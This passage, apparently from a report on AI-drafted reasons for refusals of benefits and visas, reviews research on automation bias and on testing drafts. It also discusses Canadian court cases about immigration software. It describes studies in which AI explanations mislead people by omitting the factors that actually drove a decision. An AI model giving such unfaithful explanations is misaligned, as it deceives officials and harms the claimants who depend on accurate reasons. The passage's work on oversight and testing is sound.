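
| Time for the review | Words she can read after the draft | Share of the transcript |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 minutes | 120 | 3% |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 13% |
| 10 minutes | 1,800 | 40% |
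| 30 minutes | 6,600 | all of it, with about 9 minutes left |

On these figures, she has no time to think, look at a payslip or open the statute. She could skip most of the transcript and look up particular claims instead. If the draft gives page numbers and each check takes 45 seconds, she can make three checks in a five-minute review.

A referee who held the hearing has an advantage because she may remember Samir Haddad telling her that the day shift was full. But Nevada's referees have 30 days to issue a decision, and she may have heard dozens of other cases in the meantime. A colleague who wasn't at the hearing would have only the documents.

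Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants at these hearings, told Gizmodo that the time savings happen only "if the review is very cursory". That overlooks the time spent writing rulings. A referee could consider Haddad's case as carefully as before and still save the hour she used to spend typing. But in an eight-hour day, she could review 16 cases at half an hour each or 96 at five minutes each. If managers base their targets on five-minute reviews, referees will have to hurry.

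### How officials treat advice from software

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system gave no warning.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concluded that most research suggests people can't do what these policies expect of them. In one study, police officers in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores,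 but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool had recommended releasing, so overriding the software doesn't necessarily improve decisions.

Experiments with officials have had more mixed results. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert, and they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whichever source it came from. The civil servants didn't do this, perhaps because the childcare benefits scandal had just made them wary.

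This is good evidence that officials don't trust algorithms more than experts, but it doesn't show that they check advice well. They could still trust both too much.

Real decisions at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide stronger evidence in favour of human review. Staff there decide which calls to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. After the county introduced the score in 2016, a software fault gave some families the wrong one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with those they should have seen, and found that staff had noticed risks the faulty score missed. Among calls that showed a score from 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

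Staff did less well when the score was too high. The software flagged the highest-risk calls for investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to ignore a flag. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Some of these families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't measure, but staff probably investigated others because of a computer fault.

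The hotline staff had the advantage of seeing the county's own records, which often contained the correct facts, and of having learned to do the job without a score. The tool also gave no explanation for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought an explanation might have exposed the fault, but might also have reassured staff so much that they stopped looking at the records.

### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

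In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues, an AI system advised online participants as they judged whether product reviews were positive and answered questions from a law school admission test. Adding explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

But the content of the explanation may matter. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations helped people reject wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check. A reference to page 12 of the transcript might help Haddad's referee in the same way. A persuasive paragraph about his failure to ask for a transfer probably wouldn't, because she would still have to find out what it left out.

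In *"How Do I Fool You?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested explanations designed to mislead. They showed law students explanations of a bail model that used race and gender. When the explanation left out race and gender and cited correlated facts instead, almost ten times as many students trusted the model as when it named them. The students knew how bail decisions work, but they couldn't use that knowledge to find out what the explanation had omitted.

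Language models can do something similar in ordinary prose. For *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing...*, Danry and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 1,200 people to judge whether statements such as news headlines were true. A false verdict from the AI changed people's beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation. The effect was weaker when the explanation's logic was visibly bad. That gives some hope that careful readers will catch errors, but a generated refusal can be logical and still rest on a false claim.

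An office has no motive to deceive its own referees this way, but a model can mislead them without anyone intending it. In the loan experiment, the model's explanation cited an applicant's debts against him although only his religion had changed. A loan officer who checked that explanation would find that the debts were real.

### Reviewing a draft instead of deciding the case

Two studies published in 2025 tested situations closer to that of an official reading a language model's draft, although both used doctors. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 doctors a simulated inbox with AI-drafted replies to patients. The researchers had put errors in four of the drafts. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

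In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. All of them could consult a language model's recommendations on six cases, but for half the doctors, the recommendations on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group, so the training evidently didn't protect them from the model's mistakes.

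Both studies were small, and we can't tell from either how often a benefits referee would miss a mistake. The Dutch civil servants and the hotline staff were real officials, but they dealt with predictions, not drafted reasons. Officials might do better than the doctors because they have a legal test to apply, or worse because a hearing transcript is much longer than a patient's message.

A draft is likely to cause trouble even for a conscientious referee. To write a ruling herself, she has to go through the transcript, where she comes across the supervisor's announcement. If she starts from a draft that leaves the announcement out, she may miss it unless she remembers the hearing, just as a Home Office caseworker may miss an arrest that an interview summary omits.

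The draft also influences how she reads the rest. If it begins with Haddad's failure to ask for a transfer, she will probably look for the passage where he admits it, and may take what he said next as an excuse. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side, and their answers to a later survey moved the same way. A referee may be harder to sway because she has evidence to weigh, which these writers did not, but she also has less reason to suspect that the draft is influencing her.

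### Ways to make a reviewer look harder

An official can avoid the draft's influence by deciding before she sees it. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy more if they saw it before making their own judgement.

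Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The measures, which included making people decide first, wait for the advice or ask to see it, reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an office that chooses software based on what its staff like may reject the most effective designs.

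Nevada's referees could decide first without writing a full ruling. Right after the hearing, the referee could take a few minutes to write down the outcome and her main reasons in two or three sentences. If she wrote that she believed Haddad about the announcement but thought he had to ask anyway, she could easily check whether the draft said so. Her note would also record her own reasoning before the tool could affect it.

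Linking every claim in the draft to a page in the file should make checking quicker, in line with the maze experiments. But the links direct her attention to the evidence the model used, and evidence it left out has no link. An office could have the tool list all the claimant's main arguments with page numbers, including those the draft doesn't answer. That would help if the model had found the argument about the day shift but left it out of the draft, though not if it had missed the argument altogether.

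Airports use another method to keep reviewers alert. Their software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed the need for this in a laboratory experiment. People missed 7% of the targets when half the simulated bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. Reading a ruling is a different task, so these percentages won't carry over. But if the same thing happens with drafts, referees will get worse at catching errors as the tool gets better, because they will rarely see one.

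An office could test its referees by planting a wrong date in one draft and deleting the claimant's best argument from another. The system would have to stop these drafts from going out even if a referee signed them. After 50 planted errors, the office would have a fair idea whether its referees catch nearly all of them or only a third. It should count omissions separately, since a referee who catches every wrong date may not notice when an argument is missing.

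None of this helps much if referees have no time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks can make people rely more on automated advice, and that having to answer for decisions makes them rely on it less. A minimum review time is easy to program, but a referee can open a draft and answer her email until the time has passed. Limiting the number of cases she must finish in a day would be more expensive but harder to evade.

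Nevada's plan to investigate disagreements could also help, provided it investigates some agreements too. If referees have to explain themselves only when they revise a draft, signing it unchanged becomes the easier choice. Hotline staff in Allegheny County overrode about a third of the flags even though they needed approval, so a small obstacle doesn't necessarily stop people from disagreeing. But a 98% agreement rate could mean either that the drafts are good or that the referees have stopped reading them, and planting errors in some drafts would help a department find out which.

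### A judge who said he had used AI

Giving the tool a smaller task makes its output easier to check. In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, disclosed at the end of a First-tier Tribunal decision, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), that he had used AI to produce it. The case concerned eleven appeals with about £15 million at stake, but he had to decide only whether the tax authority, HMRC, must search for and hand over more documents before the appeals went ahead.

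McNall said he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents, had treated the summaries as a first draft, and had satisfied himself that they were accurate. He said he hadn't used it for legal research. Judges don't normally have to describe their preparatory work, but he thought he should here because it was his first decision using such a tool.

He also explained why the case suited it. There was no hearing, he heard no evidence, and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was honest. The parties had set out their arguments in five written submissions, so he could compare the summaries with the originals. Both sides had lawyers who knew what they had written and could ask for permission to appeal if he had missed something.

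He ordered HMRC to make a further search and to disclose correspondence it had wanted to withhold, but he narrowed the request and refused access to the authority's internal documents. This outcome fits his statement that the judgement was his own, though a model might have proposed the same compromise. He didn't publish the summaries or say how he had checked them. He also said he used AI "principally" for summarising, so he may have used it for other things too.

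Even so, he told the parties what the tool had done and what to look for. An asylum claimant whose caseworker relies on a summary has much more to lose, and his case often depends on whether the official believes him. The Home Office doesn't tell him that the summary exists.

### When a rubber stamp may be reasonable

The law professor Adam Samaha argues in "Rubber Stamps" (2025) that the case against officials signing without thinking is surprisingly limited. Daniel Walters, reviewing the article for Jotwell, explains that Samaha separates actual power, which belongs to whoever does the work and decides, from formal authority, which belongs to whoever signs. Officials with formal authority may have far more decisions than they can study, so they may sensibly sign the less important ones without studying them and concentrate on the rest.

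On that view, a Nevada referee could quickly sign an approval that the employer doesn't oppose and spend an hour on a case like Haddad's. This seems right as long as the cases have been sorted properly. If the tool also sorts them, a sorting mistake could put Haddad's case among those nobody reads.

Walters also points out that rubber-stamping is often worse than giving the authority to whoever does the work, because a thoughtless second step takes time and adds little. An office can give a human subordinate that authority and hold them responsible, but it can't do the same with a language model. If the office dropped the referee's signature, it would at least be honest about who or what had decided, and in Europe this could give claimants the stronger rights that apply to solely automated decisions.

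According to the abstract in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, Samaha's most effective remedies, including "thoughtfulness audits" and live explanations, tend to cost the most, while cheaper ones, such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods, have limited effects. In a live explanation, the referee might have to tell a supervisor what Haddad had said about the day shift. In an audit, an auditor would have to establish afterwards whether the referee had really thought about it, which Samaha doubts they could do. Pasquale also quotes Samaha's warning that even random audits cost something.

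Samaha adds that rubber-stamping is easier to hide when machines write the reasons. Planting errors avoids part of this problem, because the office can record whether the referee caught the mistake without having to judge how hard she was thinking.

### What an agency should have to show

Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* works out what American law already seems to require of agencies that use language models to write regulations. The paper was partly a response to a Department of Government Efficiency plan to eliminate half of all federal regulations with AI's help. The plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

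Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency must explain how it chose or developed its model, how it prompted the model and tested the results, and why it considers the results reliable. Its officials must also reason through the problem themselves and make an independent effort to consider the comments. A federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider what people submitted, and Ascher and Lewis think a model's summaries could be skewed in the same way. Finally, officials must remain open to changing their minds, but a prompt can rule out the other answer before anyone has read the evidence.

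These standards concern general rules, but most of them also make sense for individual refusals. A benefits office should be able to say why it trusts its tool, and the official should consider the claimant's arguments, as some countries already require under the duty to apply one's own mind. Prompting the model to "explain why this claimant does not qualify" would clearly prejudge the case.

Ascher and Lewis call their standards provisional minimums and leave open how much human involvement is enough. Twelve minutes is obviously too little for a regulation, but Nevada can't work out from that how long a referee needs for the Haddad case. Green found the same gap in policies that require "meaningful" oversight, none of which defined the word precisely.

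His own proposal would instead require the agency to justify an algorithm before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to publish evidence that the tool improves its officials' decisions and that the planned form of review works, and a public review would have to approve the case for the tool. This would delay useful tools as well as bad ones, and a small office might struggle to produce the evidence.

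Nevada could run much of this test with the old appeals it has already used to test the tool. Some referees would decide a set of these appeals on their own, while others would review draft rulings for the same cases, including drafts with known errors and omissions. Experienced referees who didn't know which group had made each ruling would then check the results and reasons against the transcripts. If the referees with drafts made more mistakes than those working alone, the promise of human review would not be a good enough reason to launch the tool.

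## Testing reasons by machine and by sampling

A program can look up every citation in a draft before the referee opens it. An office can also rerun its drafting tool on the same file or an altered copy, but it can't repeat a human official's first reading. These tests take little effort compared with a referee's review, but each finds only certain defects, and Ruth Arden's letter about her savings would pass most of them.

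### Looking up every source

The simplest test is to search a library or legal database for each statute, case, article and quotation in a draft. The search may find the source with the quoted words, the source without them, or nothing. This doesn't require a language model, which would only produce another prediction if asked to say from memory whether a case exists.

A search would have exposed the two articles on body literacy that apparently do not exist. It would also have flagged the three listed under the wrong journals, but a clerk might have corrected the journal names without checking whether the articles supported the claims.

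A program that looks up case names would have missed the phantom quotation in *Horvath*, because the refugee board named no case. The program has to search for the quoted words too. That will cause some false alarms, since a database may lack an unpublished ruling or a writer may have changed a word. A citation can also be to a real law that is the wrong one, as when Nevada's tool cited the wrong state law in tests.

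### Checking each claim against the record

An office can check the facts in a letter by giving the letter and the file to a second language model. The model splits the letter into separate claims and labels each one as supported by the file, contradicted by it or missing from it. Arden's payslips contradict an income of 2,150. Kémy Adé's application didn't mention control panels, so this test could have caught the false duties however they got into the letter.

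The checker needs the original documents. If it received only the summary of the asylum interview, it would confirm that the claimant had mentioned one arrest. It also can't find a missing argument by checking the sentences in the letter. To find one, the office has to list the claimant's main points from the transcript and look for each in the letter. Neither check would show that Arden's address had caused her refusal.

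False alarms matter as well as missed errors. If 20 of every 1,000 claims are wrong, and the checker catches 16 of them but also flags 5% of the correct ones, then 49 of its 65 flags are false. A referee who finds that three in four flags are false will probably stop investigating them.

Asking a language model in general terms whether reasons are true may not work well. Arunkumar V gave each of three language models the rules, the applicants' facts and 2,800 explanations, and asked it to rate each explanation from 1 to 5. The models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5. Most of the explanations did name a rule that had led to the refusal, so the high pass rate alone isn't a concern. But the ratings hardly separated those explanations from the ones that named no such rule, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 where guessing would score 0.50. The models rated whole explanations. Checking one claim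 at a time may work better, but an office would have to test that on its own letters.

### The Social Security Administration's checking software

Since 2017, the US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a program called Insight to check disability decisions. In cases that go to a hearing, the judge traditionally gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision and sends it back for review, so someone other than the judge writes the reasons even when no language model is used.

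*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how Insight fits into this process. When the writer clicks a button, Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from the draft. It then fetches data about the claimant from the agency's case system and checks for about 30 possible defects. For example, it can compare an age rule cited in the draft with the claimant's date of birth. It alerts the writer but doesn't decide the case or propose a remedy.

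Disability decisions suit this kind of software because they follow five steps in a fixed order, starting with whether the claimant is working and whether she has a severe impairment. The program can therefore locate each finding in its expected place. A ruling on whether Samir Haddad had good cause to leave his job has less structure and would be harder to check this way.

Insight mainly checks the draft for internal contradictions and departures from agency policy. A draft's findings can be consistent with one another even if it overlooks a doctor's report. Glaze and colleagues say tools like Insight would need the same information as staff to be as accurate as staff.

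The agency's own early results were encouraging. Its appeals office studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which all its analysts could use the program. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work, and 21.5% of the non-users'. These figures come from an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019).

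But analysts chose whether to use Insight, so those who used it may have found more errors because they were already more careful. A second study found that more than 86% of Insight's flags were correct, but it covered only two kinds of flag. That percentage also doesn't account for defects Insight missed. One user told the auditors that Insight had found no legal errors in a decision where he had found several.

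The auditors couldn't establish whether Insight improved decisions at the hearings stage. The agency hadn't compared drafts written with and without it, or tracked whether fewer decisions came back from the appeals office. The department in charge of disability policy hadn't reviewed the flags either. In the auditors' survey, 219 of 274 users said the flags were accurate, though fewer than half of the staff who received the survey answered it.

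At the time, the agency only required decision writers to use Insight when a decision fully granted the claim. It planned to extend the requirement to refusals, where claimants need the reasons most. It also agreed to develop better measures of whether the program worked, but in 2022 Glaze and colleagues still described formal evaluations as limited.

Insight was in use at hearings and on appeal in April 2025, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025). The agency had also told the academy's task force that it might use generative AI to help write decisions. If it did, Insight would have to detect different errors. Glaze and colleagues report that nearly all the errors the appeals office found were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts that staff took. A language model would seldom leave out a standard step, but it might fill one with an invented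 finding. A score of 86% on drafts written by people wouldn't show how often Insight would detect such findings.

Since October 2024, federal money has supported improvements to several of the agency's disability systems, partly to flag problems in decision rationales, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. The agency's web page *Super intelligence at Social Security* links to a public inventory of its current and planned uses of AI. But outsiders can't easily test Insight, because the federal data catalogue's entry for *INSIGHT*, updated in March 2025, lists its data as not public.

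### Running the same file again

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. An office can measure this variation by giving its tool the same file and instructions 20 times and comparing the letters it writes. Liao and Vaughan add that a model's answers can also change after updates whose details the provider often doesn't disclose.

Suppose all 20 letters refuse Haddad, but 11 say he should have asked for a transfer, six say he wasn't credible, and three say he gave too little notice. The referee shouldn't sign any of them until she has decided which grounds she accepts. All three grounds might apply, which would make each letter incomplete, so the differences don't prove that the refusal is wrong. She could use the combined list as a checklist.

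If the 20 letters are identical, the model may still be wrong. A model that always overlooks the supervisor's announcement about the day shift will omit it 20 times. An office can also make the letters more alike by lowering the temperature setting, so the test should use the same temperature as live cases.

### Changing one fact at a time

The counterfactual test comes closest to checking whether reasons are faithful. If fixed rules decide, one run with a changed fact is enough. A language model's answers vary, so the tester has to separate the effect of the change from ordinary variation:

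1. Choose a fact that the letter cites and one that it doesn't mention. Do this before running anything, to avoid picking a fact that seems to matter only by luck.
2. Run the unchanged file 20 times, with the same model version, instructions and settings that produced the letter.
3. Change the cited fact wherever it appears in the file, leave everything else alone, and run the file 20 times.
4. Restore the cited fact, change the unmentioned one in the same way, and run the file another 20 times.
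5. Count the approvals and refusals in each set and compare them.

Haddad's letter says he didn't ask for a transfer. Suppose it doesn't mention that he gave evidence through an interpreter, and the test produces these results:

| Version of Haddad's file | Refused | Approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 19 | 1 |
| He asked for a transfer | 17 | 3 |
| He had no interpreter | 8 | 12 |

Changing the cited fact turned the original refusal into an approval in 3 of 20 runs, while changing the unmentioned fact, the interpreter, did so in 12. If both changes had the same effect, a gap this large would appear by chance less than once in 100 such tests. The unchanged file produced only one approval, so the 12 approvals are strong evidence that the interpreter affected the recommendation. A letter that leaves this out does not faithfully explain how the tool reached its recommendation.

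The evidence about the transfer is much weaker. The first two rows contain four approvals in 40 runs, and chance alone would divide them unevenly between the rows about 60% of the time. The transfer may still have made a difference, because with only 20 runs, the true approval rate after that change could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 38%.

The missing transfer request could also have been a real ground for refusal even if adding one changes few outcomes. If Haddad's short notice also counted against him, adding the request would remove one ground and leave the other, as when the housing family reduced its assets but still owned a home. The tester can check this by changing both facts together. If approvals then rise to 15 of 20, the missing request probably did matter.

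The result also doesn't show that the model treats everyone who uses an interpreter this way, because all 60 runs concern one man. To show that, the tester would have to repeat the test on many files. The altered transcript might also differ from the original in other ways. If the tester smoothed out Haddad's answers while removing the interpreter's words, the model may have responded to the smoother answers. Arcuschin and colleagues had to discard many proposed traits in their loan and hiring tests because of problems like this.

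Finally, the test covers only the tool's recommendation. It can't show why the referee agreed with it, or whether Haddad was legally entitled to benefits. An office that got this result would have good reason to ask someone to decide his case without the draft.

### Asking another model a specific question

An office can also give a judging model the rules, the file and the letter, and ask it one narrow question, which it may answer with a rating or a page reference. Asking whether the reasons are correct won't identify true reasons that give an applicant no way to reverse the refusal. Arunkumar V therefore also asked the three judging models whether the request would be approved if exactly the facts named in the explanation were changed.

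The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92, and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. These scores measure only how well a judge ranked the explanations, so an office would still have to choose the rating that counts as a pass. It would also have to test its own judge. Arunkumar V could test its judges because a program had worked out the right answer for every case.

Ratings are harder to interpret when one prompt asks several questions. The judges rated each explanation's overall quality in the same prompt, right after answering the question about the outcome, and those ratings also identified useful explanations well. But when GPT-6 Luna rated the quality of the same explanations in a separate prompt, its score for identifying useful ones fell from 0.94 to 0.89, apparently because it had not answered the question about the outcome first.

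For Haddad, the office could ask the judging model for his main argument, the page where he made it and the sentence in the letter that answers it. The referee could check that reply in a minute or two. But no program can supply the right answer on whether he had good cause to leave, so the score of 0.97 can't be assumed to hold for his case. Judging models may also be poor at noticing omissions. Arunkumar V cites a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues in which such models did little better than chance at detecting incomplete justifications for rule-governed decisions.

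A second model also helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a drafting tool produces 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000. In trials with errors that staff made up, the checking model caught 80%, so the office expects 18 faulty summaries to get through. But if the checking model tends to overlook second arrests, as the drafting tool does, it may catch only 40% of the real errors, letting 54 through. Tests with planted errors should therefore include mistakes the drafting tool has made.

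The evidence on whether models share errors is incomplete. Small models that named only one of several reasons tended to pick the same one, which suggests that they would overlook the same things if used as checkers. The judging models didn't seem to favour their own work, since no score changed by more than 0.005 when Arunkumar V left out each judge's own explanations, but several models could still miss the same errors. Using a model from another company may reduce the problem, but the office won't know by how much until people read some of the letters the checker has passed.

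### How many letters to read

The number of letters they need to read depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the true error rate is p, the rate in a random sample of n letters will typically differ from it by about √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 times that distance. Setting this equal to the acceptable margin, E, and solving for n gives:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

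The Home Office's pilot found faults in 9% of its asylum summaries. To estimate a rate near 9% to within two percentage points, an office would need:

n = 1.96² × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.02² ≈ 786.6

It would therefore have to read 787 cases. If it drew many such samples and took two percentage points either side of each result, about 95% of those ranges would contain the true rate. To halve the margin to one point, it would need about four times as many cases, or 3,147. If it could not estimate the error rate beforehand, it could assume 50%, which requires the largest sample, and read 2,401 cases for a margin of two points.

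The number of cases checked matters much more than their share of the total. An office that sends 10,000 letters a year could read 730 instead of 787, but one that sends a million would need to read almost all 787. The Home Office's specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries, which would amount to 787 only if the tool had produced about 262,000.

The formula works only if every letter has the same chance of selection. An office could number all its letters and have a program pick 787 at random. Using only letters that claimants have appealed would be easier but would bias the sample, because people with lawyers appeal more often, and people who received a convincing wrong reason may not appeal at all. Using only letters that a checking model has flagged would also bias it, by leaving out the errors the model missed. If a selected file is missing, the office shouldn't replace it with one that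 is easier to find, since badly kept files may contain more errors.

The sample also has to include the kinds of decisions whose reasons are being tested. The Social Security Administration reviews randomly selected hearing decisions before it pays claimants, and in 2014 and 2015 it reviewed 1.6% of the favourable ones, according to its Office of the Inspector General. The agency can use those reviews to estimate how often it approved claims wrongly, but not to check the reasons it gave people it refused.

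Assessors must compare each letter with the full file. If they use the summary that the official relied on, they will miss the second arrest just as she did. If the true error rate is 9% and the assessors overlook a third of the errors, they will report about 6%, and reading ten times as many letters will only give them a more precise estimate of 6%. To find out how much they miss, the office could have two assessors read some of the files separately and compare their findings.

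At an hour per file, 787 files would take one person about five months. Even then, the office would learn little about small groups. If one claimant in 20 used an interpreter, the sample would contain only about 39 such claimants, and an error rate of 9% in that group would have a margin of about nine percentage points either way. To find out whether people like Haddad receive worse reasons, the office would have to draw a separate, larger sample of their cases.

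Rare errors are also hard to measure. If assessors found no invented legal ground in 787 letters, the true rate could still be almost 0.4%, or about 40 letters in 10,000. Even an assessor who had the whole file would find nothing wrong with Arden's letter about her savings, so the office should also run the counterfactual test on some of the sampled files.

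## What applicants, tribunals and courts can find out

Ruth Arden has the letter, her own papers and whatever the law lets her ask for. With those she could disprove a false income figure, but she couldn't spot a hidden factor such as her address, or a second ground that the letter left out. She can't rerun the authority's tool with a different street in her file. The asylum claimant whose summary omitted an arrest is worse off, because he doesn't know the summary exists.

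Some applicants try to make up for the missing information by comparing results. Jagannathan describes a University of Toronto study of thousands of Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. The posters used one another's cases to try to work out how much money they needed in the bank or whether owning property helped. They might discover a crude rule this way, but probably not how several facts in one person's file combined to produce the decision.

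### Three ways to challenge a refusal

Depending on the decision, someone who has received a refusal may be able to ask the same office to reconsider, appeal to a tribunal that decides the case afresh, or apply for judicial review. These routes are likely to uncover different faults:

| What is wrong with the reasons | Reconsideration | Appeal on the merits | Judicial review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false statement about the applicant | Likely to find it if she points it out | Likely to find it | Likely to find it if the file contradicts it |
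| A second ground that the letter left out | Only if the official checks every condition | Likely to find it, because the tribunal applies every condition | Unlikely to find it if the stated ground is enough |
| A hidden factor, such as her street | Unlikely to find it | Can correct the result without finding the cause | Only with evidence from outside the letter |
| A faulty summary of her evidence | Only if someone goes back to the original | Likely to correct it if she gives her evidence again | Only if someone compares it with the original |
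| A wrong choice between conflicting accounts | May correct it | The tribunal makes its own choice | Usually leaves it alone |

Reconsideration costs little, and it was enough to reopen Kémy Adé's file. But an official who reconsiders an asylum claim may read the same faulty summary.

An appeal on the merits helps the individual most. If Arden has paid off her debt and meets every condition, a tribunal can award her the supplement without asking why the tool recommended refusal. However, the tool will still count living on Mill Street against applicants, and the next person from there will have to bring their own appeal.

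Many people can't appeal on the merits. The immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told Jagannathan that judicial review was the only option left after a refusal for most of her clients who had submitted complete Canadian visa applications. Judicial review is expensive, and an applicant who wins usually gets a new decision by another officer, who may refuse the application again with better reasons.

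### The Chinook cases

Canadian applicants have repeatedly asked judges to examine the software used in refusing their applications. Most of these cases concern Chinook, which the immigration department (IRCC) developed in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of temporary visa applications. It shows officers the facts of an application in columns and offers ready-made refusal reasons that they can adapt. IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes it as an Excel-based display tool that doesn't use AI. The cases therefore don't settle how courts will treat a language model's work, but they show how much an applicant has to prove.

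Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, wanted to start a lift installation business in Canada. An officer doubted his business plan and refused him a work permit. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), he argued before the Federal Court that the decision was based on AI. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, a point the department would dispute, but found that an officer had made the decision. He held that a court must ask whether a decision is reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

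Later applicants tried to show that Chinook had affected their own cases. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes *Raja* (2023), in which the applicant had no evidence that the tool had made the officer miss anything. Another applicant complained that an officer had given her and her relatives much the same reasons, but the court replied that they had all relied on the same documents. By January 2025 judges were asking for "clear evidence" that Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable, according to Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*. In early 2026 the court rejected a wider complaint of "mass refusal" in another entrepreneur's case, according to *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* (Yazdani, 2026).

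Two applicants relied on time stamps. One of them, Ana Karen Juárez Lopez, wanted to study fitness training. She noticed that the officer's reasons and the note about Chinook had the same time stamp. In *Juarez Lopez v. Canada* (2025), the Federal Court held that this didn't show how long the officer had spent on her application. The ruling is fair, since an officer could read for an hour and then save everything at once. But applicants rarely have better evidence.

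The other applicant, Imran Ilyas, wanted to visit Canada to explore setting up an education business. Three entries in his file had the same timestamp, 4:47:48 pm, and he argued that Chinook alone had probably decided his case. The Federal Court found no evidence of that in *Ilyas v. Canada* (2025), but he won because the officer had called his business purpose "insufficiently substantiated" without explaining why. The government's lawyer suggested that Ilyas should have supplied an itinerary or similar documents. Justice Darren Thorne said this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but it was too late to add it in court.

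Sara Sadat Shahriari won in a similar way in *Shahriari v. Canada* (2026), which doesn't mention Chinook. An officer had written that family ties or economic motives might keep her in Canada. She had no family there, and she had worked for the same employer in Iran for more than 21 years. The Federal Court set the refusal aside because the officer hadn't dealt with this evidence.

Karas and Asadi conclude that applicants must connect the software to a particular error. Ilyas and Shahriari won because anyone who compared the reasons with the application could see the errors in their refusals, whatever software the officer had used. A language model could have hidden both errors. Given Ilyas's papers, it could have generated a tidy one-paragraph refusal that mentioned his financial documents and pointed out that he had no itinerary. His case would then have been much weaker, even if the officer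 had read no more of his application.

### Whether the software's output belongs in the record

Fatemah Mehrara, who had run a production business in Iran, applied to study management in Canada. An officer refused her, partly because the course didn't seem a logical step in her career. Ziaie Moayyed, who represented her, argued that the record was incomplete without the material the officer had seen in Chinook. This included the officer's working notes, any risk indicators (warnings based on trends in earlier applications) and the spreadsheet containing them. The department deleted such material every day. The missing spreadsheets had also come up in a 2022 case, *Ocran*, but the court didn't decide the question, according to CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*.

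In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the Federal Court held that the department didn't have to produce any of the spreadsheet. Justice Michael Battista compared the notes to passing thoughts that the final reasons replace. Mehrara's file showed no risk indicators, and the rest of the spreadsheet's contents were in the department's main case system. He still set the refusal aside, because her study plan explained in detail how the course fitted her career and the officer hadn't said why that explanation failed.

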